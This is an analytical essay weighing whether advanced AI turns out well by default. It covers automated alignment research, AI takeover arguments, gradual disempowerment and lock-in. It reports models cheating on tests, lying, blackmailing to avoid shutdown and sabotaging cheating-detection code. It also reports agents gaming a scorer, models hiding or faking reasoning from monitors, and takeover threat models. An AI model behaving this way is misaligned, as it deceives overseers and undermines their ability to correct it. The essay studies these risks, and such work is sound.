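Commercial pressure also favours reliable systems. A firm that buys an AI agent to keep its accounts has no use for one that falsifies them. In *AI Alignment is the Default*, Nicholas Decker expects developers to treat AI like other technologies, testing it and patching whatever goes wrong. He doubts that anyone can align a technology that does not exist yet, and notes that writers on AI risk in the 2000s imagined a self-contained program and did not anticipate machine learning. Patching works well for faults that customers notice and dislike, but less well for flattery, which customers may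 enjoy, or for a fault that appears only after a system has control of something important.

Jan Leike, who works on alignment at Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, offers more systematic evidence in *Alignment is not solved* (2026). Early in 2025 he was worried enough about alignment to write an internal memo. One Claude model kept cheating on programming tests, OpenAI's o3 often lied, and most of the new models would blackmail people in test scenarios to avoid being shut down. By January 2026 he thought the memo had not held up well.

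Anthropic's best measure of alignment is automated auditing. One model is given a scenario, such as an imminent shutdown, and tries to get the tested model to misbehave, and another model judges the transcript. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, did much better than the two Claude models released in May, and Opus 4.5, released in November, did better still. According to Leike, OpenAI's and Google's models improved at around the same time. A model may behave well only because it recognises a test, so his colleagues removed a set of training data that had made Opus 4.5 suspicious of tests. The resulting model was less suspicious and behaved better. Leike concludes that test awareness explains little of Anthropic's progress, but says he cannot speak for other companies' models.

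Leike was more optimistic than he had ever been, but he still thought the hardest part was unsolved. He wrote that researchers were working "on easy mode" because they could read and understand what their models produced. Once models act in ways people cannot follow, researchers will be trying to improve scores they cannot inspect or fully trust.

Most published critics of this view accept that the record so far is good but doubt that it will last. Evan Hubinger, also of Anthropic, grants in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* that pre-training looks increasingly unlikely to produce a misaligned model. He worries that reinforcement learning on long real-world tasks could favour agents that seek resources and power, because these help with almost any goal. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* quotes researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who expects many methods to break down once models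 are far beyond human ability. It also reports that experiments designed to bring out bad behaviour have found blackmail, deception and cheating.

Alignment can also improve too slowly. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) describes models that become better aligned as they become more capable, but not by enough to offset the higher stakes. If serious faults become ten times rarer while the harm from each grows a hundredfold, expected harm rises tenfold. Garriga-Alonso's evidence concerns how often models misbehave, and he would need to show that this rate falls faster than the potential damage rises.

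His "default" also includes a great deal of work. He wants developers to go on doing "all the obvious things for alignment", and expects current tools to be enough if they do. Leike warns that even a solvable problem still has to be solved. Since AI companies already employ people to do this work, a good result can fairly be called the default, but the outcome would be worse if they stopped.

### Automating the work

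Leike hopes that people can build a model that is as good at alignment research as they are, make sure they can trust it, and leave it the harder problem of aligning a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human. Much less would then depend on human effort. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested the part of this plan that is easiest to measure.

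AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to correct ten known faults in small open models of roughly two to seven billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Five agents worked in parallel on each fault for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a training method and wrote a short paper on it before seeing any results. Another model checked the code and rejected any method that copied the behaviour of a stronger model or used data from the tests. The agent then trained the small model for about half an hour on one chip, and a separate program scored it. All five agents could see one another's results and build on them.

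The score is the share of the possible improvement that a method achieves:

share of gap closed = (score after − score before) / (1 − score before)

where 1 is a perfect score. A model that goes from 0.4 to 0.7 has closed half the gap. Each fault had three to five tests, and the agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the shares, which is zero if a method fails to improve even one test. Chen and colleagues disqualified any method that significantly damaged a model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, an earlier version of the paper with a bolder title, gives the results of the best methods.

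| Fault | What the model does | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits the measure of success instead of doing what the user wants | 96% |
| Deception | States what it knows to be false when under pressure | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in the material it is processing | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Grants a harmful request presented in a disguised form | 67% |
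| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape its answer | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information improperly | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions to gain needless advantages | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gives up a true answer to agree with the user | 26% |

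For all ten faults, the model trained with the top-scoring method also beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen. The methods the team chose for further trials also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. They also did better in almost every comparison when an auditing model held conversations of up to five turns with the trained model.

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 people with experience in AI safety to propose methods, giving each up to eight hours. Their 30 ideas covered seven of the faults, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. On jailbreaks, the agents closed 67 per cent of the gap, while the best human idea closed 10 per cent. The comparison favoured the agents, because the people could not test and revise their ideas, and the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 noisy attempts. Chen and colleagues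 acknowledge this and conclude only that agents can supply many promising methods for people to refine. The agents cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a human researcher.

Another trial came closer to what Leike has in mind, since a weaker model worked on a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 tried to correct all ten faults at once in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had received some but not most of its alignment training. Sonnet 5 closed 65 per cent of the gap in about 60 hours, using about 2,400 training examples. The version Anthropic released, after full alignment training, had closed 72 per cent.

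All of this concerns faults that people had already identified and learned to measure. The agents cannot work on a fault that is too rare or too new to have a test, and one that appears only over days of independent work would take far longer than half an hour to study. Chen and colleagues also did not test whether the improvements survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which is where Hubinger expects trouble. The agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope that it would score higher by chance. The monitors caught these attempts, but the agents were not trying hard to hide them, and an agent that tried harder to cheat might tamper with the scoring itself.

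*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis et al., 2026) argues that automated research could lead people to believe that a badly misaligned AI is safe even if no agent is trying to deceive them. A reader's comment on Leike's essay suggests how this could happen. Human scientists correct one another because they make different mistakes, but copies of one model tend to make the same ones. The agents in the experiment did tend to produce similar ideas. On sycophancy, the fault they made the least progress on, 98 per cent of their methods followed the same approach from the literature. This fits the commenter's concern, but a single case is weak evidence.

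People also made the automated search useful by choosing the faults, assembling and checking the tests, and writing the rules against cheating. When the agents trained against a single test instead of several, their methods did not carry over to other tests.

### Growth and adaptation

Well-aligned machines could still leave most people worse off. Techno-optimists, who regard technology as the main source of human progress, reply that earlier machines eventually benefited almost everyone. The investor Marc Andreessen wrote a manifesto for this outlook in 2023. Altman's *The Gentle Singularity* (2025) is a milder version that deals directly with superintelligence.

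Altman starts by observing that people get used to almost anything. They marvel for a few weeks at a machine that writes a beautiful paragraph, then ask when it will write a novel. He accepts that whole classes of jobs will disappear, but expects the world to grow rich so quickly that governments can consider policies they could never afford before. He also expects people to find new things to want and new work to do, as they did after the industrial revolution. He suggests that a subsistence farmer from a thousand years ago would think many of today's jobs were games.

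On this view, advanced AI can turn out well even if nobody aims at the general good. Trade makes both sides better off, so people can spread prosperity while pursuing their own interests. Adam Smith observed that the baker supplies dinner out of regard for his own interest, and humanity has become vastly richer over the past few centuries although very few people set out to enrich it.

Workers shared in the gains of industry largely because the new machines still needed people. Weavers displaced by the power loom could eventually find work that no machine could do, but AGI could do the new work too. Altman argues that humans will keep a lasting advantage because people care about other people and not much about machines. That preference may well protect the work of nurses and musicians, but it does not show that such work could support everyone who now has a job. Barnett's forecast of wages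 below subsistence suggests that it would not.

The gains from technology have sometimes reached ordinary people slowly or only after a struggle. People in industrial towns and factories could not live decently until the towns had sewers and laws limited working hours. The historical record is also biased, since no society can look back on a technology that destroyed it.

Altman himself cites social media feeds as an example of a market rewarding the wrong thing. They are very good at keeping people scrolling, but he says they do it by exploiting short-term preferences at the expense of long-term ones. Garriga-Alonso is confident about alignment, but he also fears that economic incentives could destroy everything of value, even though markets have served people well so far. In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, Zvi Mowshowitz criticises Altman for trying to convince readers that everything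 will be fine, when Mowshowitz thinks it clearly won't be by default.

Altman's essay is less of a forecast than its tone suggests. He writes that abundant intelligence and energy could bring almost anything else, but adds "good governance" as a condition in brackets. He also treats alignment as a problem that still has to be solved, whereas Garriga-Alonso expects it to happen by default. He wants companies to make superintelligence cheap and widely available only after alignment is solved, and without letting any person, company or country control too much of it. Markets do not reliably prevent such concentration, so someone would have to act to prevent it.

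### Agreement on what is good

If AI systems obeyed people and everyone were rich, the value of the long-run future would depend on what people chose to do. Some optimists expect people to choose well. They think moral disagreement persists because people are poor, hurried and bad at philosophy, and that superintelligent advisers could solve all three problems.

The fullest recent case that advanced AI will turn out well by default comes from two critics of that view, Fin Moorhouse and the philosopher William MacAskill, in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025). They were surprised by how many readers of their drafts held it. One piece of evidence for the view is that people with very different outlooks agree that health, wealth and freedom are good, and many of their disputes turn out to be about facts. Another is that over the past few centuries, opinion in much of the world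 has turned against slavery and towards democracy. Wealth should also help, because most people satisfy their desires for themselves sooner than their desires to do good. If so, even someone with only a slight wish to do good would spend most of an enormous fortune on doing good.

Moorhouse and MacAskill think these considerations give optimism some support, but not nearly enough. People with different values agree about health and wealth because these are useful for almost any purpose. As they gained more power to shape the world, their aims would diverge, and someone who cares only about pleasure would start to build a very different world from the one wanted by someone who cares about fulfilled desires.

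They also doubt that past progress will continue by itself. People today naturally think values have improved, because they judge by today's values. Many groups won better treatment by campaigning for it, but chickens cannot campaign, and designers could make digital minds unwilling to. On generosity, they estimate that billionaires give away about $50 billion a year, around 6 per cent of what their wealth could earn. People may also use AI advisers as politicians now use human ones, to learn how to get what they already want.

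Their main argument, which does not depend on what people are like today, is that widespread agreement on the right aims looks unlikely whether or not there are objective moral truths. If there are, the truth may well strike most people as alien, and they may learn it without wanting to act on it. If there are none, different people have no reason to reach exactly the same views, however long they think.

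### How narrow the target is

Rough agreement would be enough if many different futures were nearly as good as the best. In *No Easy Eutopia* (Forethought, 2025), Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that few are. They call a future "mostly great" if it has at least half the value of the best future humanity could feasibly achieve. They argue that even a "common-sense utopia", in which a hundred billion people live happily and freely, at peace and among restored nature, might fall far short of half.

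One reason is that a single mistake could spoil an otherwise excellent future. The inhabitants might mistreat digital minds, for instance, or settle too little of space. Suppose that the value of the future is the product of several factors, each scored between 0 and 1, so that a low score on any one drags down the whole. With N independent factors, each equally likely to take any value in that range, the average is

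E[V] = (1/2)^N

With five factors this is about 0.03. Three-quarters of futures score below 0.034, while the best in a thousand reaches about 0.48.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that the five factors are independent. A society wise enough to treat digital minds well would probably make fewer mistakes elsewhere. If all five factors always had the same score, the average would be one-sixth, more than five times the average under independence. The model shows how a few errors could eliminate most of the future's value, but not how likely those errors are.

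The other reason is that Moorhouse and MacAskill find only a small family of theories of value that are easily satisfied, and they think those theories are implausible on other grounds. If value grows in proportion to the resources put to good use, a civilisation confined to the Milky Way would miss nearly all the value it could have achieved, because about 20 billion galaxies are within reach. A theory can avoid this by capping how good things can get. But if it counts good and bad things separately, a civilisation spread over 10^22 stars could lose half its value through one star system's worth of suffering.

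Many people will object to the paper's standard for a "mostly great" future. A future falls short of it if a 50-50 gamble between the best feasible future and extinction would be preferable to having that future for certain. Hardly anyone would take that gamble over a common-sense utopia, and the paper acknowledges that its conclusion is unintuitive. Someone who claims only that advanced AI will by default make life wonderful by ordinary standards can accept all of the paper's reasoning.

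Even so, how much people's choices matter depends partly on the gap between a wonderful future and the best possible one. MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, illustrates this with numbers close to his own views. In his example, humanity has an 80 per cent chance of avoiding catastrophe, and the future will then be a tenth as good as it could be. Removing all risk of catastrophe would add 2 per cent of the best feasible value, while making the surviving futures as good as possible would add 72 per cent. These figures measure only the room for improvement, and MacAskill regards people's ability to achieve it as the weakest part of his case.

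### Trade between moral views

People who never agree might still make a bargain that suits them all. Suppose most people want a common-sense utopia, while a minority wants as many happy beings as possible. The majority could take the Milky Way and the minority every other galaxy, and each would get almost everything it wanted. Moorhouse and MacAskill consider such bargains the most likely route to a mostly great future. They could work even if only a small minority had the right values, and superintelligence might make them impossible to break.

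The bargain works because the two groups want different things. If both want as much of the universe as possible, each for its own specific purpose, neither has much to offer the other. They might find a use of resources that satisfies both, such as creating beings that are blissful and wise, but this is less likely the more specific their aims are. Even if their aims look similar, two groups that worship different gods may have less to trade with each other than either has with a group that mainly cares about the environment.

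Threats could make bargaining harmful. Someone indifferent to animals could threaten to mistreat them to extract concessions from someone who cares about them. If suffering counts for more than happiness, carrying out even a few such threats could cancel most of the future's value. Threats that nobody carries out could still strip the people with the best values of their resources, especially if those people refuse to make threats themselves.

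Trade also fails if a handful of people hold all the power, since none of them may hold the best values, or if a majority bans what a minority values most. A compromise therefore requires institutions that keep power dispersed, deter extortion and protect unpopular aims, and people have to build them before the bargaining starts. Full moral convergence would need much less preparation, because if it were certain, even a world dictator could be expected to discover what is good and pursue it. It therefore comes closest to producing a good outcome by default. But convergence would still take time, and people might not have that time if early decisions about AGI became permanent.

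## The view that advanced AI turns out badly by default

People who expect advanced AI to turn out badly by default give two accounts of how it would go wrong. In one, a company builds an AI more capable than any human, the AI pursues aims that nobody chose, and people cannot stop it. In the other, companies and governments come to rely on AI instead of people and so lose their main reasons for serving people, even though no AI ever rebels. Solving the first problem might do little about the second, since a government could rely on an obedient AI instead of its citizens.

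### Aims that nobody chose

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the first argument in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Soares is its president. Their thesis, which *IABIED Book Review* quotes in full, is that everyone will die if anyone builds a superintelligence with methods and understanding anything like today's. MIRI's *The Problem*, a shorter statement of the same case, puts the chance of extinction above 90 per cent unless governments intervene soon.

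MIRI sees no reason for AI to stop at human ability. AlphaGo Zero took three days to go from knowing nothing about Go to playing better than any human. MIRI also expects a superintelligence to behave as if it had goals, whether or not it has anything like human desires. Companies want AI that can finish long projects, which requires getting around obstacles. People who try to switch such a system off or change its goals would be obstacles too, so a capable system with the wrong goals would tend to resist correction.

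Developers cannot write the right goals directly into an AI. They design a learning algorithm that adjusts billions of numbers until the system performs well, and nobody understands in detail what the numbers do. Many different goals could produce the same good performance. MIRI compares this to human evolution, which favoured people who left more descendants but gave them a taste for sugar and fat. That taste was a good guide to nutrition until people invented junk food. Similarly, an AI's goals might match its makers' intentions during training and depart from them once the AI has new options.

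MacAskill, who reviewed the book, thinks the comparison shows that training does not automatically produce the intended goal, but he considers it a poor guide to how hard alignment is. AI developers try to make systems that behave well in new situations, whereas evolution had no goal of making people who would still want many children after the invention of contraception. Developers can also test a model in thousands of settings, including some designed to expose its faults, and retrain it when it fails.

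MIRI answers that no test can reproduce the situation that matters most, in which an AI could really take over. An employer learns little about whether a candidate will abuse power by giving him power in a board game while he knows she is watching. This is a real gap in the evidence, but being uncertain about what the AI would do does not make a bad result nearly certain.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith considers a lower standard in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* An AI with strange motives might still be safe if it reliably turned down chances to take power. Carlsmith, who was about to join Anthropic when he wrote the essay, is more optimistic than Yudkowsky and Soares that this could work. But he calls relying on it extremely dangerous, and wants developers who have to rely on it to move quickly to a safer arrangement.

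### Whether the wrong aims would be fatal

MIRI thinks an AI with the wrong goals is unlikely to leave people alone, because almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources and less interference. People need air, water, sunlight and land, all of which an AI could use for something else. They might also build a second AI with different goals, which would be a more serious rival than they are. Even an AI that had no reason to fear them could make the Earth uninhabitable with the heat and waste from its factories.

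To explain why such an AI would win, MIRI imagines a small nation of brilliant scientists who think ten thousand times as fast as humans. Each week would give them about two hundred years of thought. MIRI grants that experiments would slow the scientists down, but expects them to find faster ways to test their ideas.

MIRI also answers the argument that a good outcome is as likely as a bad one because nobody can predict what a superintelligence would want. A lottery ticket will either win or lose, but its chance of winning is not one in two. Similarly, MIRI thinks most goals would lead to a bad outcome. The logic of this reply is right, but it assumes that training picks goals more or less at random. Pre-training on human writing makes some goals much more likely than others.

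Another hope is that AI systems would trade with people. The economist David Ricardo showed that a party that is better at everything can still gain by trading with a weaker one. MIRI replies that the stronger party may gain more by taking what the weaker one has, and that people did not keep trading with horses after cars were invented.

*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) gives a condition for peace between people and an AI that wants their resources. Let D be how much the AI depends on people, C what a conflict would cost it, and s the share of resources that people need. Legal institutions can protect people only while

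D + C > s

Suppose people need 1 per cent of all resources. If the AI would lose 2 per cent of its output without human help, it has a reason to keep the peace even if it could win a war without losses. Once it no longer needs human help, peace lasts only while it would lose more than 1 per cent in a conflict.

The result also implies that even a modest cost of conflict might protect people, because they need only a small share of a very large economy. An AI might also have goals it can satisfy completely, which would give it little reason to take the last 1 per cent. The paper accepts that its premise of insatiable goals could be false. MacAskill also thinks people might make deals with misaligned AI systems to gain time. Such deals would work best with systems of roughly human ability, because a far more capable AI would have less to fear from breaking its word.

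### Only one try

Engineers usually make things safe by watching them fail and fixing them. Yudkowsky and Soares say this method will not work for superintelligence, because the first serious failure could leave nobody to fix it. *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* defends this premise with the history of space probes. The Viking 1 lander had worked on Mars for six years when, in November 1982, engineers sent it new software to protect its battery. The update accidentally overwrote the program that pointed the antenna, so the lander could no longer receive the updates needed to correct the mistake.

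The essay also uses the Maginot Line, the fortifications that France began building in 1929, to illustrate how someone can have many tries at each part of a problem but only one at the whole. French planners had studied the First World War carefully and had many chances to test parts of their defences. But Germany attacked through the Ardennes forest, where the planners had expected trees and aircraft to hold up an army for at least three days. By the time France learned that this was wrong, it was losing the war.

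Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, made the best-known reply in 2022. He accused Yudkowsky of confusing the claim that people must succeed on the first critical try with the claim that they can learn nothing useful before it. He argued that even if the first claim is true, researchers can experiment on weaker systems for years and use those systems to help study stronger ones. Defenders of the book answer that it describes such work as insufficient rather than useless.

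How much the earlier work helps depends partly on how suddenly AI improves. If each generation is only slightly more capable than the last, most of what researchers learn from one will apply to the next. MacAskill's best guess is that once AI can do all AI research, a single year will bring three to five years' worth of progress at recent rates. That would be frighteningly fast but still leave time for some trial and error. He gives a much larger jump a 10 to 20 per cent chance. In *More Was Possible*, a review for Asterisk magazine, Collier complains that the book does not fully explain its premises, and the speed of progress is one that badly needs explaining.

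The examples from space include successes as well as failures. Viking 1 landed safely on Mars and worked there for years, although nobody could repair it. Having only one try makes a project much harder, but some projects succeed anyway, which *Irretrievability* attributes to good theory and extreme caution. Its author thinks that AI companies have neither and resemble alchemists more than they resemble NASA. The case for near-certain disaster therefore depends more on this low opinion of the field than on having only one try.

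Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, reviewed the book and found that it leaves three questions open: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would really overthrow humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman system exists. Suppose disaster requires the pessimistic answer to all three, and each such answer has a probability of 80 per cent given the ones before it. The chance of disaster is then 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51 per cent. To reach 90 per cent, each answer would need a probability of nearly 97 per cent. A pessimist can object that there are other routes to disaster. Even so, someone who finds all three pessimistic answers plausible may reasonably put the risk well below MIRI's figure and still have cause for alarm.

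### Evidence from current models

Several experiments from 2025 examined what models learn from training besides the intended lesson. Jan Betley and colleagues further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for computer code and receives code with a security hole, without any warning. They then asked it unrelated questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On a selected set of questions, it gave harmful or hostile answers about a fifth of the time, and sometimes said that AI should enslave humans. The original model almost never gave such answers, and neither did a model trained on the same code with requests that said it was for a computer security class.

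Later that year Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found a similar effect in conditions closer to how the company trains its products. They gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it by reinforcement learning on tests where these tricks worked. Once the model had learned to cheat, it also started to feign good behaviour and cooperate with malicious users. In 12 per cent of trials it tried to sabotage code that would have helped researchers detect cheating. Ordinary safety training made it behave well in conversation, but it still misbehaved when it worked as an agent.

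Both results support the claim that developers do not simply get what they train for, but they do not suggest that models pick up goals at random. In Betley's experiment, the effect disappeared when the user had a good reason to want insecure code. In Anthropic's, most of the wider misbehaviour disappeared when the training instructions said that cheating was acceptable, although the model still cheated. The models seem to have learned from human writing that some kinds of bad conduct go together. If so, good conduct may spread in the same way. OpenAI researchers found that a few hundred harmless examples were enough to reverse the effect of training like Betley's. However, none of these models could resist retraining, and MIRI worries most about models that can.

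Outsiders cannot run such experiments on the strongest models, because their developers have not released them. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios article based on more than two dozen sources, reports that many employees of the two companies no longer believe anyone can safely release these models. The sources said the models had been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Some models hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. Some insiders think the problem is fixable, while others want the companies to stop training new models.

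The article gives no test results, and its sources may be more worried than their colleagues, so it cannot show how often the models misbehave. Still, these people have seen systems outsiders have not, and their account conflicts with the idea that alignment improves by itself as models grow more capable. OpenAI, which had shelved another model in September, told Axios that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe and that the hardest safety work is still ahead.

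Neither company's position supports the simplest form of alignment by default. But the evidence does not establish Yudkowsky and Soares's thesis either, since people may still be able to correct a model that they struggle to control in a test. It does suggest that their opponents should not count on the good record of earlier models to continue.

### Losing influence without a revolt

The second argument for pessimism applies even if each AI system does roughly what its developer or user wants. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well partly because they need people to function. People also influence them through votes and purchases, but would have much less bargaining power if nobody needed their work.

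In the United States, about 60 per cent of national income has gone to labour for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70 per cent of the economy. Most people have money to spend because somebody needs their work. If AI does that work instead, wages stop flowing to households, and businesses have less reason to produce what households want. Firms that keep people in charge of decisions may lose customers to firms that let faster and cheaper AI systems decide. Competition plays much the same role here as it does in technological determinism, but it leads to an outcome that few people would choose.

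Governments also depend on people. They need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and even a dictator has to avoid provoking his security forces too far, because soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. If AI systems produced the revenue and staffed the police and army, a government could ignore its citizens at much less risk. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to a rentier state, which relies less on taxing its people because it has income from sources such as oil. Elections might continue while AI systems drafted the laws, advised the politicians and carried out the policies.

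The comparison with oil is useful but not conclusive. Norway was a stable democracy when it found oil and remained one, so existing institutions can survive a large new source of revenue. But Norway still needed its citizens to work, pay tax and serve in its army, and no country has yet done without all three.

Ideologies that harmed their followers too badly have tended to die out because they needed living people to spread them. AI systems could keep spreading such an ideology whatever happened to its followers. Economic, political and cultural changes can also speed each other up. Companies that profit from replacing workers can use the money to influence laws and public opinion, making it easier to replace more workers.

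Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may become richer while their share of economic power shrinks. Suppose human incomes grow by 3 per cent a year and the whole economy by 20 per cent. After twenty years, incomes are about 1.8 times as large but the economy is 38 times as large, so people's share has fallen to less than a twentieth of what it was. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems compete with people for land and energy until many people cannot afford basic necessities. Kulveit and colleagues warn in the paper's abstract that the loss of influence could become effectively irreversible, and in its summary that it could end in extinction.

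### Whether owners and voters could keep control

Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, gives the most detailed reply in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. He accepts that human wages will disappear but points out that people will still own the companies, land and machines. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to human owners. If they do, competition among vast numbers of copies may keep those wages low, and governments can tax them heavily. Wealthy people can also choose what culture to pay for, so they need not accept whatever AI systems produce.

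Davidson also questions whether the process would disempower the people at the top, a small group made up of the leaders of the United States, China and a few AI companies. If engineers have solved alignment, these leaders can ask truthful AI advisers whether they are about to lose control and get help preventing it. He therefore expects power to become concentrated among a few people. He guesses that a future in which everyone loses power despite good alignment is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

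Defenders of the original argument reply that someone can hold legal power without real power. Britain collects taxes in the name of its king, who has almost no say in how the government spends them. Similarly, an AI that serves a ministry may serve the ministry's rules and interests rather than the minister. But English kings lost much of their power through civil war, an execution and a revolution, and many people would have noticed each of those events at the time.

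Ownership is also less secure than it looks, because property rights depend on a state to enforce them. People who live entirely on investments cannot earn back what they lose, as workers can. Most people own little, so Davidson's reply protects them only if governments redistribute. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes a kind of company through which AI agents could be held liable for harm, relies on politics for this redistribution. It says that people will still be able to elect representatives and regulate AI, and that governments could tax AI-run companies to support those who lose their jobs.

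That may be true at first, but a government would need a reason to keep honouring the vote once it could safely ignore voters. The condition for peace with a powerful AI, D + C > s, can be applied by analogy to the owners of obedient machines and everyone else. When the owners no longer need other people's work, those people are secure only if seizing their share would hurt the owners, or if the owners care about them. Davidson's reply is a good answer to the claim that all humans lose power, but the outcome it describes is also bad for the majority.

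*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises accounts of gradual disempowerment for assuming that AI keeps progressing without interruption while human society breaks down. That assumption needs defending, because AI depends on chip factories, power grids and international trade, which a society in serious disorder might be unable to maintain. Disorder could therefore slow AI progress.

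The gradual pace could help as well. Davidson expects people to understand the problem much better once it begins, and to have capable AI to help them respond. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sets a demanding standard for permanent disempowerment. People must lose their influence over the direction of civilisation and permanently lose any realistic means of regaining it. Depending on AI or temporarily handing over decisions does not meet this standard. Kulveit and colleagues need to show that people would lose the means of recovery before enough of them wanted to use those means. They describe a plausible mechanism, in which economic and political power reinforce each other, but do not estimate how quickly it would work.

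### Pessimists who call for a halt

Yudkowsky and Soares think disaster is the default but can still be avoided. MIRI wants a worldwide ban on developing superintelligence until people know how to align it, which MIRI thinks could take several generations of researchers. As a first step, it wants governments to build an "off switch" by tracking the hardware, confining advanced AI work to a limited number of monitored sites, and agreeing on who could order a shutdown. In his *Book Review*, the blogger Scott Alexander writes that MIRI sincerely believes its blunt message and does not want to soften it for publicity. MIRI also thinks bluntness works better, because the public might turn against AI if somebody stated the danger clearly.

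MIRI has to think that the future is very open to present action. If survival counts as 1 and extinction as 0, and a ban would raise the chance of survival from 10 to 60 per cent, then the ban's influence is 0.5. A default optimist who puts the chance of survival at 95 per cent thinks that no policy could add more than 0.05. These figures leave out how good the surviving futures would be and whether governments will agree to a ban.

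Kulveit and colleagues also think action could still help. They say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment, but they propose ways to measure it and to protect human influence.

Real hopelessness sounds different. In April 2022 Yudkowsky published a post about "death with dignity", from which Lawfare quotes in its review. He wrote that survival was unattainable and that people should instead help humanity to die with slightly more dignity. Although he posted it on April Fools' Day, its outlook was close to that of his serious writing at the time. He proposed to measure dignity by the logarithm of the odds of survival:

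log₂(p / (1 − p))

where p is the probability that humanity survives. On this scale, raising p from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000 earns about one point, and so does raising it from a third to a half. Measured by expected value, the second improvement is more than a thousand times as large. The scale gives people a reason to keep working when their influence is close to zero, which is why even this post falls slightly short of fatalism.

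A full fatalist about AI could combine MIRI's claim that superintelligence built with anything like today's methods will kill everyone with the determinists' claim that, whatever anyone does, somebody will soon build it. If both were true, the outcome would be settled and the idle argument would be correct. But Barnett and his colleagues do not expect full automation to destroy humanity, and MIRI does not accept that a halt is impossible. MacAskill worries that readers of the book will combine the two claims, decide that no ban will happen, and give up on other work to reduce the risk.

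## The view that the outcome is open until AI makes it permanent

Some writers think very different long-run outcomes are still possible, but that AI may soon make one of them permanent. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* places this view between the view that something has already settled the future and the view that nothing ever will, so nobody will ever be able to predict what intelligent beings will do over the following thousand years. On the middle view, people with AGI could keep many features of a society stable for millions of years, perhaps trillions. But they could stabilise many different forms of society, so the distant future would depend on what happened early on.

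If this view is right, people alive before the outcome becomes permanent can influence it in a way nobody can afterwards. The obvious reason to doubt the view is that almost nothing in history has been permanent.

### Why past regimes did not last

Many rulers have tried to make their social order permanent. Hitler promised a thousand-year Reich, which the Allies ended after twelve years. Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, lists the main obstacles to such permanence in *Weak point in “most important century”* (2021). Powerful people die, and their successors have different ideas. Each generation replaces the last. Governments cannot keep track of everything, natural disasters upset their plans, and rival states attack them. Elected governments mostly do not want to prevent change, because their voters expect improvements.

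Karnofsky thinks that technology could remove most of these sources of change, and that rivalry between states is the most likely exception. MacAskill argues much the same in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). He compares history to a roulette wheel, where the ball moves unpredictably while the wheel spins but always ends up in a slot. The comparison shows that a turbulent past is compatible with a stable future, but not that society has a stable state to settle into, so the argument depends on how AI would remove each source of change.

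It is unclear how much each threat to a dictator's rule has mattered. The economist Bryan Caplan argues that succession was by far the biggest cause of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. But Forethought also cites an analysis by Anders Sandberg, who found that without ageing the average dictator would have stayed in power only four years longer. If Sandberg is right, most dictators fall to other threats long before old age would remove them, and immortality would do little for a ruler who still had to fear his generals and neighbours. The case that AI could make a regime permanent is strong only if AI removes most of these threats together.

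### Storing values exactly

Before writing, people could hand down their values only by word of mouth, and each generation altered them a little. Writing helped, but a text records only part of what its writers thought. Nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible about genetic engineering. Finnveden and colleagues argue that with AGI, an institution could store a whole mind that understands its founders' aims and can apply them to cases the founders never considered. The founders could spend a long time discussing borderline cases with it. If engineers learn to copy human brains in software, the institution could even store the founders themselves.

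Such a mind could have almost any goal. It might require that people make all major decisions democratically, enforce a ban on certain weapons, or ensure that everyone reveres a particular religion.

Computer memory is not perfectly reliable, but keeping several copies makes errors extremely rare. Suppose that each copy of a stored digit has a 1 per cent chance of changing before the next check. With three copies and a majority vote, an error occurs only if at least two copies change, and the chance of that is about 1 in 3,400. With five copies it is about 1 in 100,000. The chance keeps falling exponentially as the institution adds copies, so even extreme reliability requires relatively few of them.

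The calculation assumes that the copies fail independently, but an earthquake could destroy every copy in a data centre. The institution would therefore keep copies in many parts of the world, and eventually on other planets, and replace any it lost. Only a worldwide disaster or a deliberate attack could then destroy them all.

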